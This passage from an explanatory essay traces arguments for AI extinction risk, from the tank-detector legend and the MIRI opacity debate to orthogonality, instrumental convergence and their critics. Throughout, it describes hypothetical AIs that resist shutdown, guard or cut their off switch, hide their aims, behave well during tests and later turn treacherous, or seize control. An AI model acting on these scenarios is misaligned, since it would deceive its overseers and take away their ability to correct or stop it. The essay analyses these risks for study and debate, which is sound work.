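The argument doesn't apply to every move, since beginners can predict many of a grandmaster's moves, such as taking an undefended queen. It is also about behaviour, and leaves open whether anyone can read the mechanism. A machine can evidently be unpredictable and still be readable. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was largely the work of human programmers who could not have beaten him. When Yudkowsky mentioned in 2013 that its play was nothing like Kasparov's reasoning, Amodei asked whether it was really so opaque. He said you can look at the tree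 of moves the program considered and summarise which replies it expects and how it would answer them.

### The tanks

The argument about learning from examples usually comes with a story. In the chapter's version, quoted in the LessWrong post *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each set until it got every picture right. To check that it had not just memorised them, they tested it on the other 100, and it got those right too. They gave the network to the Pentagon, which soon returned it, complaining that it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests.

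The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. The held-back photographs could not reveal the mistake because they also showed tanks only under cloud and empty forest only in sunshine. A cloud detector would misclassify a tank in sunshine or an empty forest under cloud. If all four combinations were equally common, it would be right half the time, which is no better than chance.

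Yudkowsky used the story as an example of what he called technical failure, where a system does not work the way its builders think it does. Philosophical failure, by contrast, is trying to build the wrong thing. A builder who could read the network's rule would have seen the problem at once.

The event probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that traces the story through dozens of tellings, found no first-hand source and very little agreement on the details. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and they are in forests or in the desert. In the earliest written version in the collection, a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the photos with tanks were taken in sunshine and the photos of empty woods under cloud. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the real difference was in how two rolls of film had been developed.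 One man recalled hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The blogger Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* that the Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", while a book Hubert Dreyfus published the same year repeats it almost word for word without saying so.

The tank story may have started as a question from the audience. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He had suggested that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Philco-Ford ran a real project of this kind in 1962 and 1963. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, remembered it as a success, good enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A related report describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the photographs,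 so the network may not have been able to rely on brightness as Fredkin suspected. The essay links Fredkin's question to Kanal's project, which is plausible but a guess.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the tank parable "might or might not be fact". Fraser (1998), whose telling Yudkowsky cited, thought it didn't matter whether the story was true, because it perfectly illustrated how hard it is to understand any trained network with more than a few dozen neurons. But its truth matters somewhat, because a made-up failure is not evidence of how common real ones are. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the story among its incidents and attaches the essay that debunks it.

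Real cases exist, though most are less dramatic. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Torralba and Efros found in 2011 that a program for recognising cars fell from 57% accuracy to 36% when they tested it on a different photo collection, because it had learned features of the original collection as well as of cars. A later study found that an older kind of image classifier recognised horses by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. A neural network in the same study relied on the horse itself, although it may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them. The essay concludes that biased data is a real problem, which the tank story exaggerates, and that systems which pursue the wrong objective are a bigger worry.

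The LessWrong post asked readers for cases where a mistake like this had done serious damage. They suggested spam filters and a face-tracking camera that people had called racist. One reader had sat on the floor to teach a dog to roll over. When the reader gave the command from a chair, the dog shuffled to the right and crashed into the wall.

The logical point holds even if nobody ever photographed a tank. As with the molecular smiley faces, if two rules fit all the examples of one sort, more examples of that sort can't distinguish between them.

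### Hibbard and Allen reply

The chapter then applied the lesson to Bill Hibbard's proposal for machines that value human happiness, which Yudkowsky thought might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one simple type of neural network. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to prefer those that bring a reward. Hibbard regarded it as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, whatever the learning algorithm, so he thought the failure of a primitive tank detector proved nothing about it.

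Yudkowsky answered by email that nothing in the pixels of a photograph determines which pile it belongs in. If the Army had wanted a cloud detector, it might have been dismayed that its network kept detecting tanks.

Yudkowsky gave an example with fifteen training pictures. Three human smiles go in the "plus" pile, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car go in the "minus" pile. The machine then becomes superintelligent and has to sort eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three molecular smileys. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide eighteen things between two piles, and all are consistent with the first fifteen pictures. More computing power does not reduce that number. Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way as the Army's if it had been trained on the same photographs.

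No learning method treats all 262,144 possibilities alike. Each favours some rules over others, often those that are simple in its own terms, and much depends on whether these match the rules that people find natural. Yudkowsky more or less agreed, saying that the missing information had to be in the AI's "prior state". His example shows that a mismatch is possible, but not that it is likely, and given how sure he was of one, he arguably should have explained why.

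By 2004 Hibbard also no longer wanted programmers to define happiness for the machine in advance. He suggested that people's agreement should keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness, so that someone could object to the first molecular smiley. Yudkowsky thought the problem would recur, because the machine might produce tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" instead. The two men disagreed about whether the mistake would come to light while people could still correct the machine, and the emails don't settle this.

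Allen sounded wearier in his 2012 reply. He found no fault with the chapter's warnings, but thought them about as useful as telling an investor to buy low and sell high. He had first heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier, which would make it older than any written version in the collection. If the story's moral was not to rely on backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, it was already familiar.

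He also objected that Yudkowsky jumped from a small network to a superhuman one without explaining the steps between them. A machine that reasons in explicit steps might carry quite different risks from one that learns implicitly, as might a machine descended from self-driving cars compared with one descended from military robots. This seems to be the most damaging criticism of the chapter, because whether people will be able to understand an advanced AI surely depends on what kind of AI it is, and Yudkowsky had said very little about that.

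### A mind designed to be understood

Yudkowsky's remedy was to build only what you can understand, as the designers of computer chips do. He cited a theorem that Rice published in 1953, which implies that no procedure can examine any program and always say correctly whether it multiplies numbers. Suppose a program first runs some other calculation and multiplies only if that calculation finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such a program multiplies could also tell whether the calculation finishes, and Turing had proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Yet chips multiply reliably, because engineers choose a design they understand instead of starting with an arbitrary one and trying to work out what it does.

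Yudkowsky (2001) had already tried to do this for a mind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out the design of a benevolent AI at nearly book length. He would not rely on the AI being too stupid or too badly informed to do harm, since that would stop working as it improved. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force, so its safety had to depend entirely on its goals.

To show how the goals might fit together, he invented a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic there would aim to prevent accidents and would pick whichever side the evidence favoured, so it would not need a rule about left or right. A programmer could in principle trace any action of such a machine back to an aim and a belief about how to achieve it. A network that has learned from examples need not contain aims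 and beliefs that can be traced in this way.

Yudkowsky was fairly hopeful that the AI could learn what "Friendly" meant. Sceptics liked to describe an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and kills everyone by turning the whole Solar System into a computer. Yudkowsky replied that the story shocks people only because they all immediately recognise this as unfriendly. He argued that if an AI fully understood whatever lets us recognise it, the design might not need compromises. This argument looks hasty by his own later standards, because a machine could understand what people would call unfriendly without caring whether it acted that way.

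The goals also had to survive the AI's changes to itself. Suppose each change has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging them. The chance that they are still intact is then about 37% after 1,000 changes and under 1% after 5,000. With independent risks like these, a very reliable but imperfect method will eventually fail if the AI rewrites itself often enough. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky suggested mathematical proof as a way out. Manufacturers can't repair a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers guide a theorem-proving program through a proof that the chip is correct, and a simple checker verifies each step. Once checked, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI might be able to do the engineers' part too, and prove that each new version of itself would keep the old goals. Yudkowsky offered this as one possible approach and did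 not work out the details.

But a proof covers only what somebody has stated exactly, and nobody had defined being good to people as exactly as multiplication is defined. The outside world was another difficulty. Luke Muehlhauser said in 2013 that engineers verifying software could check the core of its decision-making, but "they can't formally verify against the universe."

In 2006 Yudkowsky announced the new chapter as the replacement for his 2001 design and asked people to redirect their links. In his email to Hibbard that June, he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a section that rederived a standard result. He said that some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held, and that it was "far easier to say what is wrong than what is right." By 2013 he was calling the 2001 work horrible. He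 still thought an AI had to be understandable from the ground up, but he had no design for one.

### How much may be opaque?

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met with three friendly critics to discuss MIRI's plans. The critics were Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and called opacity an urgent problem. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript it published (MIRI, 2014), so the wording is not always exactly what people said.

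Amodei said that nobody builds image-recognition systems with safety in mind and that "you can't understand internally exactly what the system is doing", but he doubted that an AI using one would necessarily be dangerous. The AI might see something wrongly and act on the mistake, but it could also learn the limits of its own vision. He asked at what level of a machine its overall goals begin to matter, since Yudkowsky seemed to be saying that they matter at every level.

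Yudkowsky accepted a good deal of opacity. He was "basically happy" to put an opaque learned part in a Friendly AI if the learning procedure was well understood and the part supplied only beliefs. Opaque parts that chose actions made him nervous. If an opaque part also decided how the AI would modify itself, he was ready to give up, though perhaps another fifty years of research could get something useful out of it. These views applied to the algorithms of 2013 on the computers of 2013, and the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon would worry him much more.

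He drew the line there because, as he put it, "reality bites back" against false beliefs. An AI that comes to think things fall upwards will make wrong predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can detect. But if a tenth of its values change, no observation contradicts the change, and the AI can't use the other nine-tenths to detect the error.

This distinction is sensible, but the tank story fits it badly. The Army's network only perceived, and the Pentagon's own tests exposed its error. The story supports Yudkowsky's worry only if somebody uses the network's output to pursue a goal, such as destroying whatever it classifies as a tank. But then the opaque perceptual part helps determine what the goal means in practice, and it is no longer clear that its opacity is harmless.

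Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical research people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the start needs the least research but requires persuading many more developers to cooperate early. He and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how far statistical tests could guarantee good behaviour.

Steinhardt then asked why an AI's concepts had to be transparent if people could ask for its predictions. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's concepts weren't transparent to him, yet the two of them could talk. Yudkowsky replied that they shared a visual cortex, an auditory cortex and a common language, returning to the argument about minds unlike ours. He said that if you picked one of an AI's millions of daily goals at random and asked for a translation, you might get five pages, because the AI would have to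 explain all the concepts first.

They tested this on an imaginary AI that designs a facility to cure malaria. Yudkowsky supposed that the design also contained the seed of another small AI, labeled something like "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and that people built it because the explanation was too hard to follow. Amodei thought people would catch it by asking the AI what it expected to happen with and without the component, since the two forecasts would eventually differ. Yudkowsky granted that this could work, unless somebody had stopped the AI from looking more than a year ahead in an attempt to make it safer.

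Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate. Karnofsky said it also mattered how much developers would want transparency.

Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had always looked first for algorithms that worked and only afterwards tried to interpret them. If interpreting them was hard, he thought people would "give up on it… and use it anyway, of course." Steinhardt thought making a program work and understanding it were more closely linked, because making it work requires debugging, and debugging requires some understanding.

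Yudkowsky was pessimistic, but he did not foresee which algorithms were coming. He remarked that neural networks were still around "but they lost, right?", and Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing in the field. Yudkowsky replied that the newer ones were at least less mysterious, since researchers could look at the intermediate units and see what categories the system was forming. He thought people were now happy to have theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed.

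## How do the two premises lead to a fear of extinction?

An AI system could be much smarter than its makers and completely mysterious to them without doing them any harm. To get from the two premises to extinction, the early writers needed further claims about what such a system would try to do. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) supplied several of them in *The Basic AI Drives*. Bostrom (2012) refined these in *The Superintelligent Will* and used them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the argument to a wide audience. Yudkowsky supplied most of the other claims.

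The argument has six steps, and the words in brackets show which premise each step relies on:

1. A very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one. (Smarter)
2. Almost any goal gives such a system reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal and gather resources. (Smarter)
3. People care about many things at once, and a powerful system whose goal left some of them out could ruin the future for us. (Smarter)
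4. Developers cannot tell which goal a system has. (Not understood)
5. A system with a bad goal would behave well until it was strong enough not to, so its good record would reassure people wrongly. (Both)
6. By the time it misbehaved nobody could stop it, so the first failure might be the last. (Both)

The claims about goals matter only if machines become very capable, since a weak machine with a pointless goal can't do much harm. A system can hide a bad goal only if it is clever enough to pretend to have a good one and nobody can read its goal directly. People lose the chance to correct their mistake only if the system is too strong to stop and they didn't notice the problem in advance.

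This table shows what there is to fear if one of the premises is false, or both are:

| | People understand it | Nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker than people** | Ordinary accidents and misuse, which its makers can trace and fix | Baffling mistakes, like those of the tank detector in the story, which people can notice and survive |
| **Superhuman** | Owners who choose a foolish goal, or who use the machine against everyone else | A bad goal that nobody detects until it is too late to change it |

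Understanding a superhuman machine would not be enough to make it safe, because a dictator might understand his perfectly and use it to do harm. But the fear that MIRI describes, of a machine that kills everyone although nobody wanted it to, mostly belongs in the bottom right-hand cell.

### Almost any goal

Bostrom called the first claim the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal means at right angles, and he pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

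This sounds less odd given that Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, none of which settles what the end should be. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, but observes that the man could still plan impeccably.

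The young Yudkowsky had thought that a superintelligence would discover what is right and then do it. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts, and even that anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, but he argues that a machine could be excellent at planning without being able to grasp them. He makes only small exceptions to the thesis, such as that a very stupid system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and that an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

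The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't establish how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. A doctor could in principle combine great medical skill with a wish to poison people, but few patients worry about this, because they know something about how people become doctors. The thesis removes one reason to feel safe, but anyone arguing that we are in danger still has to say something about the goals machines will have.

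### Why a chess robot might resist the off switch

In March 2008 Omohundro (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) asked a conference audience to think about a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. He said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." If someone switches it off, it will play no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to draughts. More computing power would improve its game, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid taking other people's computers.

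Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning they will be present unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. Bostrom thought the word was misleading. Most adults fill out a tax return because not doing so would get in the way of nearly everything else they want, but nobody has a drive to do it. Similarly, the robot would protect itself because being destroyed would get in the way of its goal, not because it had a drive to survive.

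Omohundro also had to explain why a machine would pursue one goal so consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles until his money ran out without being any better off. Omohundro argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would find such flaws and remove them. It would end up acting as though it gave every outcome a score, called its utility, and always chose the action with the highest expected score.

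An ordinary chess program does none of this. Stockfish searches through board positions, which don't include its own off switch. Omohundro's robot needs a model of itself as a machine that people in the room can unplug, and a goal that concerns the room as well as the board. That takes a much more capable system than Stockfish, even if it plays chess less well.

Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some means are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal might keep using resources. If it had to make exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them and then use spare resources to check the count again and again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would carry on if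 checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. People might get in its way, and Bostrom notes that they also "certainly constitute physical resources" it could use.

He also gives exceptions, which popular versions of the argument tend to leave out. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain. It might have little use for more intelligence, like the young sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, then settles there for good and digests part of its brain. An agent surrounded by equally powerful rivals might lose more than it gained by grabbing resources, so the thesis applies most clearly to a machine with no serious rivals.

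In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligent machine might get so far ahead that nobody could oppose it. If its goal could be almost anything, and almost any goal gave it reasons to take control of everything, disaster was likely unless people prevented it beforehand.

### Leaving something out

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that giving the machine a goal close to what people want might not be enough, because human value is "fragile". AI researcher Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk) recounts one of his examples. A machine whose goal included everything people care about except their dislike of boredom might find the best possible moment and repeat it for ever.

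The size of the error depends on how powerful the machine is. Suppose a cook is told only to make a cake sweeter. A cook with a small bag of sugar will make a sweet cake, but a cook with an endless supply will end up with a bowl of sugar.

Grace thinks the boredom example proves less than it seems to, because deleting a value altogether is a large change and the argument is supposed to be about small ones. The same reasoning would show that human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose looks dreadful. But programs that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She suggests that people leave out boredom when they try to write down human values from memory, which was closer to the plan in 2009.

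One reader replied under Grace's post that testing whether an AI has understood our values is much harder than testing whether it has understood faces, since anyone can see when a face is missing a nose. I think Grace's objection badly weakens the argument as Yudkowsky first put it, because a machine that learns from a great many examples will probably not miss anything as obvious as boredom. The reader's reply saves part of the argument by shifting it from how wrong the AI's goal would be to whether anyone could tell that it was wrong.

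Grace makes one large exception, for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the right goal. If training accidentally produced such a system, its real goal "could be just about anything."

### What a thousand successes are worth

Bostrom imagined a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperated with people as long as this helped it calculate more. If it ever expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, he wrote, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn." In his book, he calls this the treacherous turn and describes a machine that foresees it and deliberately behaves well until then.

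A long run of good behaviour would normally be reassuring, but in the 2013 conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky discussed why it might not be. Jacob Steinhardt had suggested that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee, and Yudkowsky said he trusted them to do exactly what they guarantee. If you drew 1,000 times from a barrel whose contents really didn't change, and nothing went wrong, he would "totally trust" the next draw to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure.

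A standard calculation gives almost that figure. Suppose that before testing a machine you think every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next trial fails is

1 / (*n* + 2).

Before any trials this is 1/2, and after one success it is 1/3. After 1,000 successes it is 1 in 1,002.

The formula assumes that the next trial comes from the same barrel. Yudkowsky denied that this would be true of an AI that had gone from weaker than people to far stronger. Returning to his example of the tiny smiley faces, he imagined an AI that makes people happy 10,000 times without a fault, because while it is weak it has no other way to produce smiles. Then it becomes able to make the faces directly.

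Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Dario Amodei thought it must have a very brittle picture of the world. Yudkowsky answered, much as he had answered Hibbard, that the AI knew the difference perfectly well. He added that the less the programmers could see inside the AI, the more ways it could go wrong without their noticing in advance.

Steinhardt objected that the world changes all the time, and a system that broke whenever something changed would never get far enough to be dangerous. This is a good answer to worries about incompetence, but a system with the wrong goal could cope well with every change and pursue that goal more effectively after each one.

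### Tests and inspections

A system that recognised tests and behaved well during them would be harder to catch than the smiley-face AI, which isn't hiding anything. Suppose developers think there is a 5% chance that a system has a hidden aim, and that the system would pass every behavioural test whether or not it had one. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 would have a hidden aim, but all 1,000 would pass. Even after a million tests, the chance that any one of them has a hidden aim would still be 5%.

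Suppose the developers can also look inside the systems, using an inspection that catches 80% of hidden aims and raises a false alarm for 10% of harmless systems. It would catch 40 of the 50 systems with hidden aims and clear 855 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 865 systems it clears, 10 would have a hidden aim, which is about 1.2%, down from 5% before the inspection. Even this rather unreliable inspection lowers the risk more than a million tests did. A second inspection would reduce the figure to about 0.3% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, but whatever hid those 10 aims the first time might well hide them again. The example doesn't show how well anyone can inspect a real system.

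The result depends heavily on the assumption that a bad system passes every test. If each test independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of a hidden aim falls from 5% to about 1.9% after 100 clean tests, and to about 1 in 2,900 after 500. So people who rely on testing have a reasonable case as long as bad systems sometimes slip up and the tests are varied enough to give them chances to do so.

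This is why understanding matters so much to the argument. Developers can make up for not understanding a weak system by testing it a lot. But as a system gets better at telling a test from real use, its good behaviour reveals less about what it is aiming at, and developers increasingly need another way to find out.

### Only one chance

People have made most technologies safer by learning from accidents. Yudkowsky said in the MIRI conversation that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could "plot on neat charts". He didn't expect such a series, because he thought the worst problems would appear only after an AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly, and by then it would be too strong to correct.

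Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might make some other mistake first, such as badly misunderstanding how the world works, and so never become a threat. He thought an AI's safety might be connected to whether it works at all. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but said that an AI can work without being safe.

That seems right, but it doesn't show that there will be no warnings. If AI improves over years, and many companies build many systems, some will probably be bad at hiding their aims and people will catch them. People would also have to act on these warnings, and a sudden intelligence explosion would leave much less time to do either. The claim that the first failure may be the last therefore depends on how fast machines improve, as well as on how smart they eventually become.

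### Pinker and the drive to dominate

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined but stood by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and uses our bodies as raw material.

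Pinker's best-known objection is that intelligence doesn't come with a drive to dominate. He argues that people often want power over one another because natural selection favoured ancestors who sought it. Designers don't have to give a machine this desire, and it won't develop one just by getting better at solving problems. In Robbins's (2026) satirical account of the exchange, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker gets a point for calling intelligence a mechanism rather than an elixir.

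Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from any particular goal. The chess robot has no goal of dominating anyone, but power would help it keep playing chess by preventing people from unplugging it. Pinker's objection works well against the idea that an AI will crave power as a tyrant does, but the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on that idea. To defeat the argument, Pinker would have to show that machines won't have goals that make power useful, or that they will also have other goals that restrain them. Robbins reports Alexander's belief that a machine can have goals its builders never intended, which would make either of those hard to guarantee.

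### Thorstad and the bank

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) disputes instrumental convergence itself in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He thinks its defenders conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that many agents will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The argument for extinction requires the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two.

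Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money and influence, but very few would want to rule the world even if they could.

Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose, for example, that switching off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among three others. If you rank the four outcomes at random, the top one will require staying on three-quarters of the time, which gives the agent a reason to stay on. The theorem makes this precise for a large class of problems by counting the ways to rearrange an agent's values. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources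 at the expense of others.

Thorstad replies that we can learn little about any actual agent from the rearrangements. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling his preferences among those four options would make him a criminal. But his actual preferences did not come from a shuffle, so it doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one.

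He also imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep, and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more states than there are outside it, so by the same counting most agents would choose to go there. If that sounds silly because a clever machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states was already a poor guide to what agents would choose.

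The best reply comes from another philosopher, Christian Tarsney (2025), whose *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems are too narrow but thinks the idea is partly right. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of results. If one position lets an agent do everything another position allows, and more, no goal gives it a reason to prefer the narrower one.

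Most real choices are not so clear. In an example adapted from one of Tarsney's proofs, there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the others will choose A, because B leaves a 1 in 6 chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the others will choose B, which gives it a 1 in 2 chance instead of 1 in 3. Which position gives the agent more power therefore depends on what it wants.

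Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and trying to get it is risky. It predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power is useful for almost any goal. This fits Bostrom's remarks about rivals, and it makes the argument depend on machines being far smarter than people.

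I think Thorstad is right that nobody has proved the strong claim. But in the bank example his other values restrain him, and developers of an opaque system can't directly check whether it has any. He does offer some evidence from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he says is far from the best. He told it to suppose it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

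This is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about what a much more capable system would do, because a system with a hidden aim would give the same answer. Thorstad could reply that we need a reason to suspect a hidden aim before we discount good behaviour, and that the 5% in the calculation above is arbitrary. Much of the disagreement is about what that starting figure should be.

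### Grace and the corporations

Grace agrees that a machine which always maximised some score might well try to control everything, but she doubts that people will build many machines like that. A thermostat that took every opportunity to keep your room at 68 degrees might end up with a vast mining empire, and customers would prefer one that didn't. She imagines a household robot that keeps the house tidy by following an enormous number of simple rules about where to move next, without ever looking for new ways to do it.

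She is also unsure that machines would fix their own inconsistencies as Omohundro expected. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences will still be circular.

A reader answered that competition will favour the more single-minded machines, because an AI told to accumulate money will earn more than one told to behave like a human investor. Grace herself expects companies to build machines that are more single-minded than is good for everyone else, since other people will bear some of the harm. But she sees no reason to expect extreme single-mindedness.

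Even a machine with selfish goals might not find it worthwhile to take over. Grace would like some good romance in her life, and she grants that controlling the universe would help, but it would take far too much effort to consider. She also doubts that one clever machine could make taking over easy. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A machine somewhat smarter than any one person would still be much less capable than a whole society. But developers can run many copies of a machine, and Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, so a large enough number of them could be more like a society than like one brilliant person.

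In one objection, Grace replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power, and can do things no individual can. They cause plenty of trouble, but few people expect them to exterminate us. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders and who need the same air and food as everyone else. Investigators can also read a corporation's memos and question its staff. Grace responds that if such differences keep us safe, the argument about AI should include them. Adding them is fairly easy, since an opaque, superhuman machine would lack most of these safeguards.

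Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already addresses Grace's objections, or that a slight change to the argument removes them. They think current alignment methods are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. Grace herself concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

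Someone who gives each of the argument's six steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, gets a total of about 26%. To reach 90%, as MIRI's research leaders do, a person who relied on this argument alone would need to be more than 98% sure of every step. A defender of the higher figure can fairly answer that there may be other routes to extinction, whose probabilities would have to be added.

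## What changed when AI came to be trained instead of designed?

In most early versions of the argument, a machine has the goal that somebody gave it, and the danger is that they chose the wrong one. Yudkowsky wanted builders to use only parts they understood. But the most capable systems came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers of units. Developers don't write a goal into such a network, and they can't simply read one off its weights. Opacity, which Yudkowsky had treated as a mistake that careful builders could avoid, became normal in AI.

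### The mathematical programme

MIRI spent much of the 2010s on mathematics. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) quotes MIRI's 2017 technical agenda. MIRI wanted an agent that reasoned reliably, tolerated errors and pursued the right goal. Its researchers thought nobody could write out people's intentions in full, even for simple tasks, so the agent would have to learn them from data. Similarly, a program can learn to recognise cats although nobody can write a rule for what a cat looks like.

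Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, illustrated the difficulty in a 2017 talk with a scene from the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional AI, because Mickey's instruction left out the other things he cared about.

MIRI also tried to design an agent that would let people switch it off. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for bringing coffee. If it gets nothing for being off, it has a reason to guard the switch. If it gets 20 points for being off, it will press the switch itself or frighten you into pressing it. If it gets exactly 10, it has no preference, so it has no reason to keep the switch working and may cut the wire if it is in the way. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that MIRI had "tried and failed" to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it. Soares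 had already said in 2020 that MIRI's main newer line of research had largely failed. In 2024, the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research.

Even if researchers had found a successful formula, they might have had no way to put it into a trained network. In his talk, Soares separated the part of an AI that holds the goal from the part that chooses actions to achieve it. A trained network has no labelled part that holds the goal, so developers can't replace the goal with a better one.

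Deep learning also removed a practical reason to understand a system. In the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt had expected that getting programs to work would require some understanding of them. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) quotes OpenAI's account of building GPT-4, a language model released that year. The company reliably predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. So developers could roughly predict how well a bigger model would perform without understanding how it would work.

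### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote in June 2022, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will kill everyone. He would settle for an AI that could carry out a task big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, as long as it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

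In item 25, Yudkowsky wrote that we have no idea what is going on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices". A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the weights of the staircase network would fit in one with two rows and two columns. He complained that graphs of where a model focuses its attention don't help determine whether it was planning to kill us.

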